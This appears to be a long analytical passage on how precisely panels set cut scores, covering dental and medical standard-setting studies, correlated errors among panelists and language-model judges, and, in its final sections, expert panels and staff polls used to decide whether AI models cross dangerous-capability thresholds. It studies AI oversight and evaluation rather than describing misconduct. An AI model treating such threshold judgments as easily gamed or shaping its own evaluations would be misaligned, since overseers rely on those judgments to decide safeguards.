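### Two groups from the same dental faculty

*Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* found an even larger gap between two very similar panels. Twelve dental specialists at the National University of Malaysia, all new to standard setting, attended a workshop together. The organizers then divided them into two groups of six, matched for gender, ethnicity, experience, academic rank and dental discipline. The groups worked in separate rooms, each with its own moderator. Both moderators had the same written instructions, and an observer checked that they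 followed them. The panelists completed three rounds of ratings, the last after a discussion.

| Method and type of item | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff, 20 multiple-choice items | 49.3 | 65.8 | 16.5 |
| Ebel, 20 multiple-choice items | 47.4 | 55.9 | 8.5 |
| Angoff, 10 short-answer items | 52.0 | 56.7 | 4.7 |
| Ebel, 10 short-answer items | 48.3 | 47.8 | 0.4 |

For the Angoff ratings of the multiple-choice items, the individual cut scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points in Group A and 1.9 in Group B. The simple formula gives standard errors of 1.1 and 0.8 points, so the two groups should typically have differed by about 1.4 points. The actual difference was 12 times as large. The researchers rated the intraclass correlations, 0.87 and 0.80, as good.

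Discussion had presumably brought the panelists' ratings closer together, so the final spread is a poor measure of how much they differed at the start. But even a much larger initial spread would not easily explain the gap. Shulruf and colleagues surveyed 17 clinical teachers, whose individual cut scores had a standard deviation of 11.4 points. If the panelists' cut scores had varied that much, the difference between two groups of six would have had a standard error of 6.6 points, and the 16.5-point gap would still be 2.5 times that.

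The study cannot identify the cause. Each moderator led only one group, so any effect of the moderator cannot be separated from the effect of the members and their discussion. Group B's members had a median of 21.5 years of teaching experience, compared with 14 in Group A, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance. Group A's cut scores were all close to 50 percent, the fixed pass mark the university already used, and its members may have leaned toward this familiar number.

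The smaller difference with the Ebel method is easier to explain. In this method, panelists sort the items by difficulty and relevance and then apply an expected percentage of correct answers to each category. The researchers report a single set of percentages that the panelists had agreed on. If both groups used it, they could differ only in how they sorted the items.

The researchers describe the Angoff cut scores for short-answer items as consistent because the difference was not statistically significant. With six people in each group, however, a test can miss quite large differences, so a non-significant result does not show that the two panels agree. The 4.7-point gap is nearly twice the standard error that the final spreads imply, and it might have mattered to students near the cut score.

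### Two groups of Canadian dentists

Buckendahl, Ferdous and Gerrow (2010), in *Recommending cut scores with a subset of items*, also split a single panel, for Canada's 300-item dental licensing examination. The 35 panelists first discussed the borderline candidate together. Group A (18 members) then gave yes/no Angoff ratings for the full test, while Group B (17 members) did so for a random half of the items. Both groups then used the bookmark method on the full test. The cut scores below are out of 300, and those from the half-test have been doubled.

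| Method and round | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff, round 1 | 216.6 | 204.0 | 12.6 |
| Angoff, round 2 | 214.1 | 204.4 | 9.7 |
| Bookmark, round 1 | 225.2 | 226.7 | 1.5 |
| Bookmark, round 2 | 216.3 | 218.4 | 2.1 |

About 10.5 percent of candidates would have failed with Group A's final Angoff cut score, compared with 5.6 percent with Group B's. Differences between the two sets of items explain only part of the gap between the cut scores, since real candidates' results suggest that these differences should have moved the cut score by about 2 points.

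The close agreement on the bookmark cut scores suggests that the two groups did not differ much in severity. The groups' results are not fully independent, however, because by then all the panelists had spent many hours on the same examination and had seen how candidates performed. The final difference of 2.1 points was also smaller than expected, given that the spread within the groups implies a standard error of 5.6 points for the difference, and a single close result could easily be luck. Panelists' cut scores still varied widely within each group, so the group averages could be close even though individual panelists disagreed.

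### The same panelists on a second occasion

Having the same people rate a test again after several months shows how much of their first ratings was due to chance. In *Standard setting*, George, Haque and Oyebode (2006) asked seven psychiatrists to rate 50 multiple-choice items for medical students in Birmingham, England. The panelists agreed on a definition of the borderline student but did not discuss the items or see any results. Six months later, a panel of five, including three members of the first, rated the same items. The correlations between these three panelists' first and second ratings ranged from 0.59 to 0.74.

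Within the panels, the intraclass correlations for a single panelist were only about 0.39 and 0.46. The correlations for the average of the whole panel were higher, at 0.82 and 0.81, because averaging hides individual differences. The psychiatrists therefore agreed with their own earlier ratings more than they agreed with one another. This suggests that much of their disagreement came from settled opinions about particular items, which a single set of ratings cannot separate from slips. The estimate is very rough because it comes from only three people.

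Slips of this size would hardly affect a cut score. Suppose a panelist's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points across the 50 items, and a third of the variance is accidental. The accidental part then has a standard deviation of 11.5 points for one item, 1.6 for one panelist's cut score and 0.6 for the average cut score of seven panelists.

However, a correlation does not show whether panelists have become stricter. George and colleagues report a pass mark of 58 for the first panel but no pass mark for the second, so we cannot tell from their study how stable the cut score was.

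*Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* describes research from 1992 by Norcini and Shea, in which four panels judged items from two medical examinations. The panels' average item ratings correlated at 0.92 to 0.97. In a follow-up two years later, some individual estimates had changed, but the cut scores remained consistent with the earlier ones. In the original study, but not in the follow-up, panelists had seen how difficult the items were for real candidates.

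A cut score can be stable over time even when the panel effect is large. A panel of unusually strict experts will probably be strict again two years later, and the two cut scores will agree because the same people set both. A retest measures how reliable those people are, but provides little evidence of what others would have decided.

### Why the results differ and which design to choose

Panel size explains some of the contrast between the teacher-licensing and dental results. More than 530 educators took part in the 16 Praxis studies, or about 17 per panel, compared with six in each Malaysian group. If panelists disagreed equally in both cases, the smaller panels would have a standard error about 1.7 times as large. The differences between panels imply standard errors of 2.3 points for one Praxis panel and 11.7 for one Malaysian group using the Angoff method on multiple-choice items. The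 scales differ, and the second figure comes from a single pair of groups, but panel size alone is unlikely to account for a fivefold gap.

The amount of guidance probably matters more. The second Praxis panel received a detailed description and turned each statement into concrete indicators, with help from the person who had led the first panel. The Malaysian dentists defined the borderline student as someone who performed just well enough to practice safely and meet the course's learning outcomes. Two groups can accept that definition and still picture quite different students. The preparedness panels had to decide what an occupation demands of a trainee in mathematics or reading, with little established practice to draw on.

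Performance data can also make separate panels agree more closely. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* suggests that access to item difficulties may explain the consistency in Norcini and Shea's study. This cannot explain the Praxis results, since those panels had no performance data. When two panels see the same data, they may agree partly because both followed it.

The choice of design should depend on the decision that the cut score will inform. A program that wants to know whether its panelists gave considered judgments can ask the same people again. Splitting a panel into groups that work separately is a good way to find out how much the discussion adds to the error, and it costs little more than an ordinary meeting. A state that has already accepted a description and wants to know whether other educators would translate it into a similar score can use two panels that share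 the description. A licensing board that must defend the standard itself needs panels that write their own descriptions, because candidates could reasonably object that another group would have defined competence differently.

A program that can afford only two panels can still investigate why their cut scores differ. It can give both panels the same short policy statement, have each write its own description under its own facilitator, and record the cut scores before either panel learns the other's result. If the cut scores are far apart, the panels can exchange descriptions and rate a sample of the items again. If each panel's ratings then move most of the way toward the other's, the descriptions were probably the main cause, and the program can settle on one wording before it sets the final cut score. If the ratings barely move, a better description will not solve the problem, and the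 program will need more panels to find out how widely expert opinion varies.

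## Shared error and the make-up of the panel

Panels sometimes differ by more than the spread within each panel would predict. This happens when the members of a panel share something that moves their cut scores in the same direction. They may have trained at the same hospital, read the same research or heard the same explanation from a facilitator. If this shared background leads them to expect too much of the borderline examinee, adding panelists who have the same background will not correct the error.

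### How correlation limits a larger panel

Suppose individual cut scores have a variance of *V* across all the panelists an organization might have invited, and the cut scores of any two members of the same panel have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. A panel of *n* members has *n* variances of *V* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρV*. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's mean:

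variance of the mean = *V*[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n* = *ρV* + (1 − *ρ*)*V* / *n*

If *ρ* is zero, the variance of the mean cut score is the usual *V*/*n*. Otherwise only the last term shrinks as the panel grows, and the variance never falls below *ρV*. If individual cut scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and a correlation of 0.3, *V* is 64 and *ρV* is 19.2, so the standard error cannot drop below 4.4 points. It is 5.0 points with 8 panelists and 4.7 with 15.

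This floor does not show up in the panel's own ratings. Each panelist's cut score is the sum of a part shared by the whole panel, with variance *ρV*, and an individual part, with variance (1 − *ρ*)*V*. The standard deviation within a panel depends on how far each panelist is from the panel's mean. The shared part cancels out of these differences, so the squared standard deviation is on average only *V*(1 − *ρ*). The usual formula divides this by *n* to estimate the variance of the mean. The true variance of the mean is larger by a factor of [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / (1 − *ρ*), whose square root is the correction factor used earlier for panels that had converged through discussion.

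| Panelists | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

In the example with 8 panelists, the organizer would typically report a standard error of 2.4 points when the true figure is 5.0. The ratio of the true standard error to the reported one increases with the size of the panel, because the reported one falls toward zero while the true one levels off. A large panel of like-minded people therefore produces a slightly more precise cut score than a small one, but its reported standard error is more misleading.

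In generalizability theory, the variance of the shared part is the panel variance, so *ρ* is the panel effect expressed as a share of the total variance:

*ρ* = panel variance / (panel variance + variance of individual cut scores within a panel)

In the earlier worked example with 10 panelists and 100 fixed items, the panel effect of 3 points has a variance of 9, and the individual cut scores within a panel have a variance of 38.25. This gives a *ρ* of 0.19 and a correction factor of 1.8, which raises the standard error from 2.0 to 3.6 points, the same increase found using the variance components.

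By the same formula, *n* panelists with a correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent panelists. Eight panelists with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and no panel with that correlation can be equivalent to more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and described them as remarkably low.

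Estimating *ρ* requires several panels, which few programs have. The 12 pairs of bookmark panels that set cut scores for academic preparedness imply a *ρ* of roughly 0.4 in the final round, if each panel had about eight members. With so few pairs, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

### Which other panelists might have served

The correlation depends on the population from which the organization could have drawn its panel. Suppose teachers at one school would set an average cut score of 70 and teachers at another school an average of 60, with a standard deviation of 5 points within each school. If the organization draws panels only from the first school, the teachers' cut scores vary independently around 70 and *ρ* is zero. If a panel is equally likely to come entirely from either school, the panel variance is 25, the variance within a panel is also 25, and *ρ* is 0.5.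 Eight teachers from the first school would give the same ratings in both cases, and the usual formula would give a standard error of about 1.8 points. That figure is correct if panels come only from the first school, but if they could come from either school, the standard error is about 5.3 points.

An organizer who reports a standard error should therefore say which population the panel represents. "Teachers at this school" and "qualified teachers in general" are different populations, and a candidate who objects to the cut score usually has the second in mind.

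Recruitment can also make the correlation negative. In the earlier example of panels with five strict practitioners and five lenient academics, *ρ* is −1/9. The correction factor is then zero, as it should be when every panel recommends the same cut score.

Even a correctly calculated standard error leaves out some shared errors. If everyone in a profession overestimates what beginners can do, the average over all possible panels from that profession will be off by the same amount. To detect the mistake, an organizer needs judgments from outside the profession or evidence about how examinees actually perform.

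### What the simulation assumed about experts

If like-minded panels are a problem, mixing people with different levels of expertise seems an obvious remedy. The best-known argument for doing so is in *Insights into the Angoff method*, a 2016 simulation by Boaz Shulruf and four colleagues. They simulated 100 panels for each of the 49 combinations of seven panel sizes and seven test lengths, both ranging from 5 to 80. Each simulated panelist had a degree of strictness, accuracy and influence over colleagues. The true cut score was always zero, so the researchers could measure how far each of the 4,900 panels was from it.

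Panels with a wider internal spread tended to be further from the true cut score, but the correlation was only 0.226. Squaring it gives the earlier finding that the spread explained 5.1 percent of the variation in precision. The second round, without test data, slightly increased the average distance from the true cut score, from 0.0600 to 0.0613. The simulation of that round gave influential panelists more weight in the average but did not let anyone correct a misunderstanding. The increase is therefore evidence against deferring to influential colleagues, but not against discussion in general.

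The researchers sorted the panels into ten groups of 490 by their members' average characteristics. Panels that were neither strict nor lenient came closest to the true cut score. The members' average accuracy mattered little, because independent random errors largely cancel out. The researchers concluded that a panel of mixed expertise would be more precise than one of only experts or only non-experts.

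That conclusion depends on the assumption that experts are stricter. For a simulated panelist with random error of size *A*, one component of strictness averaged 1 − *A*, so more accurate panelists tended to set higher cut scores. The true cut score was fixed at zero, so the experts' extra strictness was an error by definition.

In an invented example, experts set cut scores with a standard deviation of 3 points and non-experts with a standard deviation of 8 points. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of a ten-member panel under three assumptions. The mixed panel has five experts and five non-experts.

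| Assumption | All experts | Mixed | All non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 4 points too strict, non-experts 4 points too lenient | 4.1 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Experts right on average, non-experts 8 points too lenient | 0.9 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Both groups right on average | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The mixed panel is best only in the first row, where the two groups' biases cancel. The researchers partly recognize this by recommending mixed panels "unless there is clear evidence" that the experts are not stricter. This exception covers the third row but not the second, where experts are stricter for good reason, perhaps because they have seen what happens when a barely competent person does the job.

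Differences in panel size also weaken the comparison of the ten groups. The average strictness of 5 people varies four times as much as that of 80, so the strictest and most lenient groups must have consisted mainly of small panels. Small panels' averages contain more random error, which would have made the extreme groups look worse even without any bias.

The assumption that experts are stricter rests partly on Verheggen, Muijtjens, Van Os and colleagues (2008), *Is an Angoff Standard an Indication of Minimal Competence of Examinees or of Judges?*, in which 13 panelists rated 120 items and also answered them without an answer key. The panelists differed considerably in strictness, and their estimates depended on whether they knew the answer to the item. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues found that panelists gave lower estimates for items they had answered incorrectly. If this is generally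 true, panelists who know more will tend to set higher cut scores because more of the items seem easy to them.

Verheggen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that organizers should select panelists who could answer every item, which is almost the opposite of the practical conclusion from the simulation. This would remove the variation that comes from gaps in panelists' knowledge, but it would also leave a panel whose members all find the test easy. The standard error would not reflect any overestimate of the borderline examinee that they shared.

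### Real panels with different backgrounds

Researchers have rarely been able to check whether experts are more accurate, because it is hard to establish both who is an expert and what the right answer is. Maurer, Alexander and colleagues (1991), in *Methodological and Psychometric Issues in Setting Cutoff Scores Using the Angoff Method*, studied a setting where they could confidently tell experts from non-experts and estimate the items' true scores. The experts' ratings were both more accurate and more reliable. This is better evidence on the value of expertise than a simulation, whose results depend on the chosen parameters. It shows that experts predict performance on items better, but deciding how well a person must perform to deserve a license is a different judgment, which cannot be checked against the items' true scores.

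The choice of panelists can have very large effects. In *Reliability and credibility of an angoff standard setting procedure in progress testing*, Verhoeven, van der Steeg and colleagues (1999) asked eight recent graduates to rate 146 items from a test covering all of undergraduate medicine. They calculated that 10 such panelists rating a full test of 250 items would give a cut score precise to within one percentage point. They also judged recent graduates to be suitable panelists, partly because the resulting pass rate was close to that of a standard that adjusts for test difficulty.

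In a later study, 14 people who wrote items for the test rated the same 146 items. The two panels' average item estimates correlated highly, so the panels largely agreed on which items were hard. But 57 percent of candidates would have failed under the item writers' cut score, compared with 7 percent under the graduates'. Consistent differences in strictness between members of the same panel accounted for only 1.5 percent of the variance in the item writers' ratings and 0.4 percent in the graduates'. Members of each panel were therefore about equally strict, and no one could have predicted the large difference in failure rates from either panel's ratings alone.

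The researchers considered the item writers' cut score less credible. Its failure rate of 57 percent is a reason to doubt it, but does not show that 7 percent is right, and the fixed pass mark they used for comparison would have failed 55 percent. They suggested studying panels that include both groups. Such a panel would probably set a cut score between the two, depending heavily on how many members came from each group. The organizer could at least see from the wide spread within the panel that the two groups disagreed.

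Some researchers recommend more similar panelists instead. Keser, Doğan and Soysal (2023), in *Analysing the Impact of Professional Seniority on Determining Cutscore with Generalizability Theory*, had 40 mathematics teachers in Ankara rate 20 items. They divided the teachers into junior and senior groups of 20 each, then reanalyzed only the 10 most junior and the 10 most senior. For the Angoff method, the share of variance due to differences in strictness fell from 27.7 to 4.2 percent among the junior teachers and from 23.4 to 4.0 percent among the senior ones. Keser and colleagues concluded that panelists with similar lengths of service set more consistent cut scores.

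Their results do not show that such cut scores are more precise. Selecting similar people reduces the spread within a panel, but if length of service affects strictness, the variation reappears as a difference between junior and senior panels. It is also unclear whether similarity caused the reduction, because the 10 most senior teachers still ranged from about 17 to 36 years of service, compared with 11 to 36 for the whole senior group. The reduction could instead have come from a few unusually strict or lenient teachers dropping out of the analysis.

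When the 10 most junior teachers used the Nedelsky technique, the estimated item variance was zero. They had similar experience, but as a group they did not consistently distinguish hard items from easy ones.

### Language models as panelists

Language models are an extreme test of the value of agreement, because an organizer can collect as many judgments from them as the budget allows. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 faculty members with five models from different developers. Both groups rated all 120 items of a second-year medical examination in the United Arab Emirates without discussion. They had the same training material, the correct answers and the students' earlier grade averages.

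| | 10 faculty members | 5 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cut score (percent) | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Lowest and highest individual cut score | 59.2, 81.2 | 66.2, 72.2 |
| Panelist variance | 52.6 | 7.1 |
| Standard error, items fixed | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Correlation with the share of students who answered correctly | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The same 52 of 73 students would have passed with either cut score. This is promising, since the models had no information about the faculty's ratings. However, the cut scores were so close partly by luck. Given the two standard errors, they would typically differ by about 2.7 points even if both groups had the same underlying average. A gap of 0.2 points or less would occur only about 6 percent of the time.

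The models' smaller standard error is harder to interpret. Kassab and colleagues caution that the models may have agreed because they had similar training data and designs, and that the grade averages may have drawn all the panelists toward the same level. The models gave quite different accounts, when asked, of how they had defined the borderline student. One had used the range of grades near the pass mark, while another had inferred the student's performance from the difficulty of the items. If these accounts are accurate, a shared picture of the borderline student cannot explain the agreement, so a common influence such as the grade data is more likely.

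Studies of models in other judging tasks show that their errors are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, nine such models are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas models with independent errors would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it. Kohli estimates that a panel of 10 people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on such tasks.

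Using models from different companies may not reduce shared error much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56 when judging which of two responses was better, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

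These correlations do not apply directly to cut scores, because they describe errors on individual items. If models overestimate borderline examinees on some items and underestimate them on others, their shared errors partly cancel in the total, but a shared tendency to be too strict or too lenient does not. For example, if the five models' cut scores had a correlation of 0.4, their standard error would be 2.7 points instead of 1.3. The faculty members all taught at the same school, so their standard error of 2.3 points may also be too low.

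Kassab and colleagues ran each model only once. Repeated runs would show how much a model's cut score varies by chance, but little about what other models would recommend, just as retesting the same human panelists shows little about what other panelists would recommend. Suppose one model's cut scores have a standard deviation of 1 point from run to run, and the average cut scores of different models have a standard deviation of 5 points. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.1 points for the average of 100 runs of one model. But that average still has a standard error of 5 points as an estimate of what models in general would recommend.

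In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored student essays in Portuguese, and 11 of them also scored essays in English, with at least three runs per essay. One or two runs were enough for a stable score, and further runs did not make the scores more accurate. On the Portuguese essays, scored out of 1,000, the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, even though all the models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Replacing a model with a newer version changed the average score by up to 133 points.

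Repeated runs are still useful for detecting when a new version or prompt has changed a model's judgments, but they cannot correct a bias. Sunkavalli removed much of the models' bias by calibrating them against 30 to 100 essays already scored by people. Standard setting has no equivalent set of correct answers, so a model's cut score can only be calibrated against a human panel's, and any error the panelists share will carry over to the model.

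### When a like-minded panel is the better choice

In some fields, only a few people know enough to judge the items, and most of them have studied or worked together. Adding people from outside would reduce the correlation between panelists, but it could also increase *V*, because some of the new members would be guessing. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the panel.

Suppose the experts' cut scores have a shared variance of 10 and an individual variance of 15, while those of a mixed panel have a shared variance of 5 and an individual variance of 95. Suppose also that both kinds of panel are right on average.

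| Panelists | True standard error, experts | True standard error, mixed | Reported standard error, experts | Reported standard error, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The expert panel is more precise with 8 members, despite a correlation of 0.4, because a panel that small cannot average out the non-experts' large individual errors. The mixed panel is more precise with 30 members. But the expert panel's reported standard error is much too low at every size. An organizer may have good reason to choose the experts, but their close agreement is not evidence of precision.

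Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which diversity helped when the added judges were nearly as accurate as the others. On one set of comparisons, the three leading models averaged 92 percent accuracy and five smaller models averaged 66 percent. A mixed group of six leading models and the five smaller ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.4, but its majority vote was right less often than that of the three leading models (91.5 versus 93.3 percent). On another set, the three leading models averaged 71 percent and the smaller ones 65 percent, and the mixed group's majority vote was right more often than that of the three leading models (71.3 versus 68.0 percent).

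An organizer can investigate why a mixed panel disagrees by having members answer the items before rating them, then comparing each subgroup's ratings with examinees' results. Members who cannot answer the items or tell hard ones from easy ones probably lack the necessary knowledge, and leaving out their ratings is defensible if the organizer set that rule in advance. Members who rank the items accurately by difficulty but set a different cut score, as the recent graduates and item writers did, disagree about how much a borderline examinee should know. Leaving out their ratings would reduce the standard error only by hiding that disagreement. Publishing each subgroup's cut score is more informative and lets the authority that adopts the standard choose between them openly.

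## What is known about expert panels that judge AI capability thresholds

Experts can judge AI capabilities in two ways. They can set the test score that marks a dangerous capability, just as they would set a cut score for a licensing examination. They can also decide whether a particular model has reached a level that a policy describes in words, such as being able to replace an entry-level researcher. A mistaken cut score affects every model tested, rather than just one.

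A threshold stated in words is easier to misunderstand than a test score, because each expert has to picture the level before comparing the model with it. Two experts may disagree because they rate the model differently or because they read the threshold differently, and a yes or no answer does not show which. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, accept both kinds of threshold, giving a test score and "high-school level performance" as examples, but they want experts to be able to agree on whether a result exceeds the threshold. They consider disputes far less harmful during test design than after the results are in.

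### Expert-set thresholds in the STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers describe tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in the reports they publish with new models. The standard has 28 criteria, each with a minimum requirement for half credit and further requirements for full credit. The criteria concern only the quality of the reporting, so a thorough report on a poor test could earn full credit.

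Developers can make a test score meaningful by showing how human experts did on the same test. Without that baseline, they need another reference point, and STREAM allows them to ask experts what score would be concerning. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented report in which the panel has eight biosecurity experts: four senior academics, two people who have worked in biodefense and two specialists in evaluating biological capabilities. Over three rounds of a modified Delphi process, the panel reaches consensus that scores of 45 to 65 percent are moderately concerning and higher scores are highly concerning, which sets two cut scores, at 45 and 65 percent.

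The table shows what a report must contain on the points that matter most for such a panel.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-set reference point | Brief description of the method | Justification and main uncertainties |
| Agreement among people grading the model's answers | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa |
| Disagreement over what the results mean | Whether any notable disagreement arose | Summary and how the developer dealt with it |
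| Human baseline | Summary statistics | A measure of uncertainty |
| Model's score | A measure of uncertainty | Number of test runs |

STREAM requires developers to give a confidence interval or similar figure for a model's score, but a sentence or two on the main uncertainties is enough for an expert-set threshold. In another of the invented passages, a model scores 47.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 42.1 to 52.5. If this were the test for which the eight experts set their thresholds, readers would know that the model's true score might be below 45, but not whether another eight experts would have chosen 35 or 55.

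The required agreement statistic does not fill this gap. It measures how closely graders agree on which answers are correct, which helps to establish the model's score, but the graders do not consider which score is dangerous. The rule on disagreement over results applies to the later decision about a particular model. In the rule's invented example, three of the eight core members of a developer's safety team object to the risk rating, and a panel of three outside experts upholds the rating by two votes to one.

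For full credit, developers must also state which score ranges would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether they defined those ranges before or after running the test. This requirement would help a threshold panel, because a panel that already knows a model's score may be tempted to put the threshold just above it.

### The Delphi process

The Delphi process collects expert judgments while limiting direct contact between the experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the core principles of the process as repeated rounds, anonymized feedback and controlled interaction. Typically, each expert privately gives an estimate and reasons, a facilitator circulates a summary without names, and the experts revise their estimates. This repeats until the estimates settle or are close enough together.

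This resembles an Angoff study with several rounds, but the anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful panelist to dominate. The last round's estimates are still not independent, because the experts can move toward the group's average, as the eight panelists in the earlier example did.

STREAM's invented example describes the panel's agreement only as "consensus", which could mean that all eight experts named the same score or that they accepted a compromise. Three rounds would have produced good evidence on stability, but the example gives no figures for any of them. It also includes no generalizability analysis or second panel, and it doesn't mention ratings of individual questions. Without those ratings, nobody could check whether the experts underestimated the difficulty of hard questions.

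### Thresholds on real tests

Developers already compare models with cut scores on their own tests. In the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists thresholds, most of which represent a number of hours of human work. On one task, making code run 200 times faster counts as 8 hours of work, and making it run 300 times faster counts as 40 hours. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools), which is below the 8-hour threshold, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, which is above the 40-hour threshold.

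That difference comes from measuring the model, but on another set of tasks the position of the threshold matters. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored 0.604 and 0.612 on those tasks, both above the threshold of 0.6, but a threshold of 0.61 would have separated them. The results table gives no error for any threshold and none of the four kinds of evidence about how precisely people had set them. Mythos Preview exceeds most of these thresholds, but Anthropic did not use the results to decide whether the model had reached the level that requires stronger safeguards.

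*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a standard-setting study. The researchers chose five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity puzzles that lists the fastest human team's solving time for each. Times for the five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, experts assumed that it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the chance that criminals using that model would succeed in creating malware. The researchers told the experts that the chance without a model was 25 percent.

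The experts worked in two groups, which met online at the same time. The researchers put people from the same organization into different groups and included both the public and the private sector in each. For every puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss the puzzle with their group, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate. This followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi process in which experts talk to clear up ambiguities and share evidence rather than to reach consensus.

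Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven stayed to the end. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The table shows the average estimates of the other five, three of them in Group A and two in Group B.

| Time of the fastest human team | Group A, first and final estimate | Group B, first and final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 31, 28 percent | 25, 26 percent |
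| 42 minutes | 44, 42 percent | 29, 28 percent |
| 123 minutes | 40, 39 percent | 30, 30 percent |
| 244 minutes | 52, 58 percent | 34, 33 percent |
| 330 minutes | 70, 72 percent | 38, 38 percent |

For the hardest puzzle, the final estimates were 70, 70 and 75 percent in Group A and 38 and 38 percent in Group B. The experts within each group agreed closely, but the group averages were 34 points apart. Treating the five experts as independent gives a standard error of about 8 points for their combined average, while Brennan's formula for two groups gives 17.

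Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that can solve hard technical problems. Group B regarded the puzzles as isolated exercises that reveal little about the messier work of developing real malware. Discussion probably widened the gap between the groups' estimates. Their average estimates for the first puzzle were only 5 points apart before anyone had spoken. At the last puzzle, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had convinced them to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The groups may also have disagreed from the start, and harder puzzles may have made the disagreement more visible.

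Anyone who decides how much risk is acceptable can turn these probability estimates into a cut score. Suppose a regulator wants stronger safeguards once the chance of success reaches 35 percent. Linear interpolation between the final averages would put Group A's cut score at puzzles that take the fastest human team about 25 minutes, and Group B's at puzzles that take more than four and a half hours.

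Murray and colleagues printed every estimate from both rounds, so their small pilot study offers more evidence about precision than the other cases here. The estimates show the agreement within each group, the changes between rounds and how the separate groups compare. The study lacks only a generalizability analysis, which would be very imprecise with five experts. The comparison between groups doesn't capture error from the scenario, the 25 percent baseline or the order of the puzzles, because these were the same for both groups. Some participants felt that the rising difficulty of the puzzles had nudged them toward a higher estimate each time.

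Later projects have kept this approach and added language models as experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a human study using the IDEA protocol and a simulated Delphi panel of models. Simulated panels are easy to repeat, but repetition would not remove errors the models share. *Scalable Delphi*, which is about evaluating such panels, cites a study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and showed a positive bias.

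Studies of AI risk can sometimes recruit many experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if current trends continue. The study did not set a cut score. Its experts could fill 13 separate panels of 20, but far fewer of them would be qualified to judge a test on making pathogens more dangerous.

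### Polls of a developer's own staff

When models pass nearly every test a developer has, the decision about safeguards depends more on judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is a description in words, and the company asks some of its staff whether a new model meets it. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 already has a section on such a survey.

The poll on Claude Opus 4.6 is the best documented. Anthropic released the model in February 2026 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, and the poll was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached Level 4 in AI research. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the poll in detail.

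Sixteen employees took part. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools, the model could serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at the company. Eleven of the sixteen chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic then contacted the five by direct message and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

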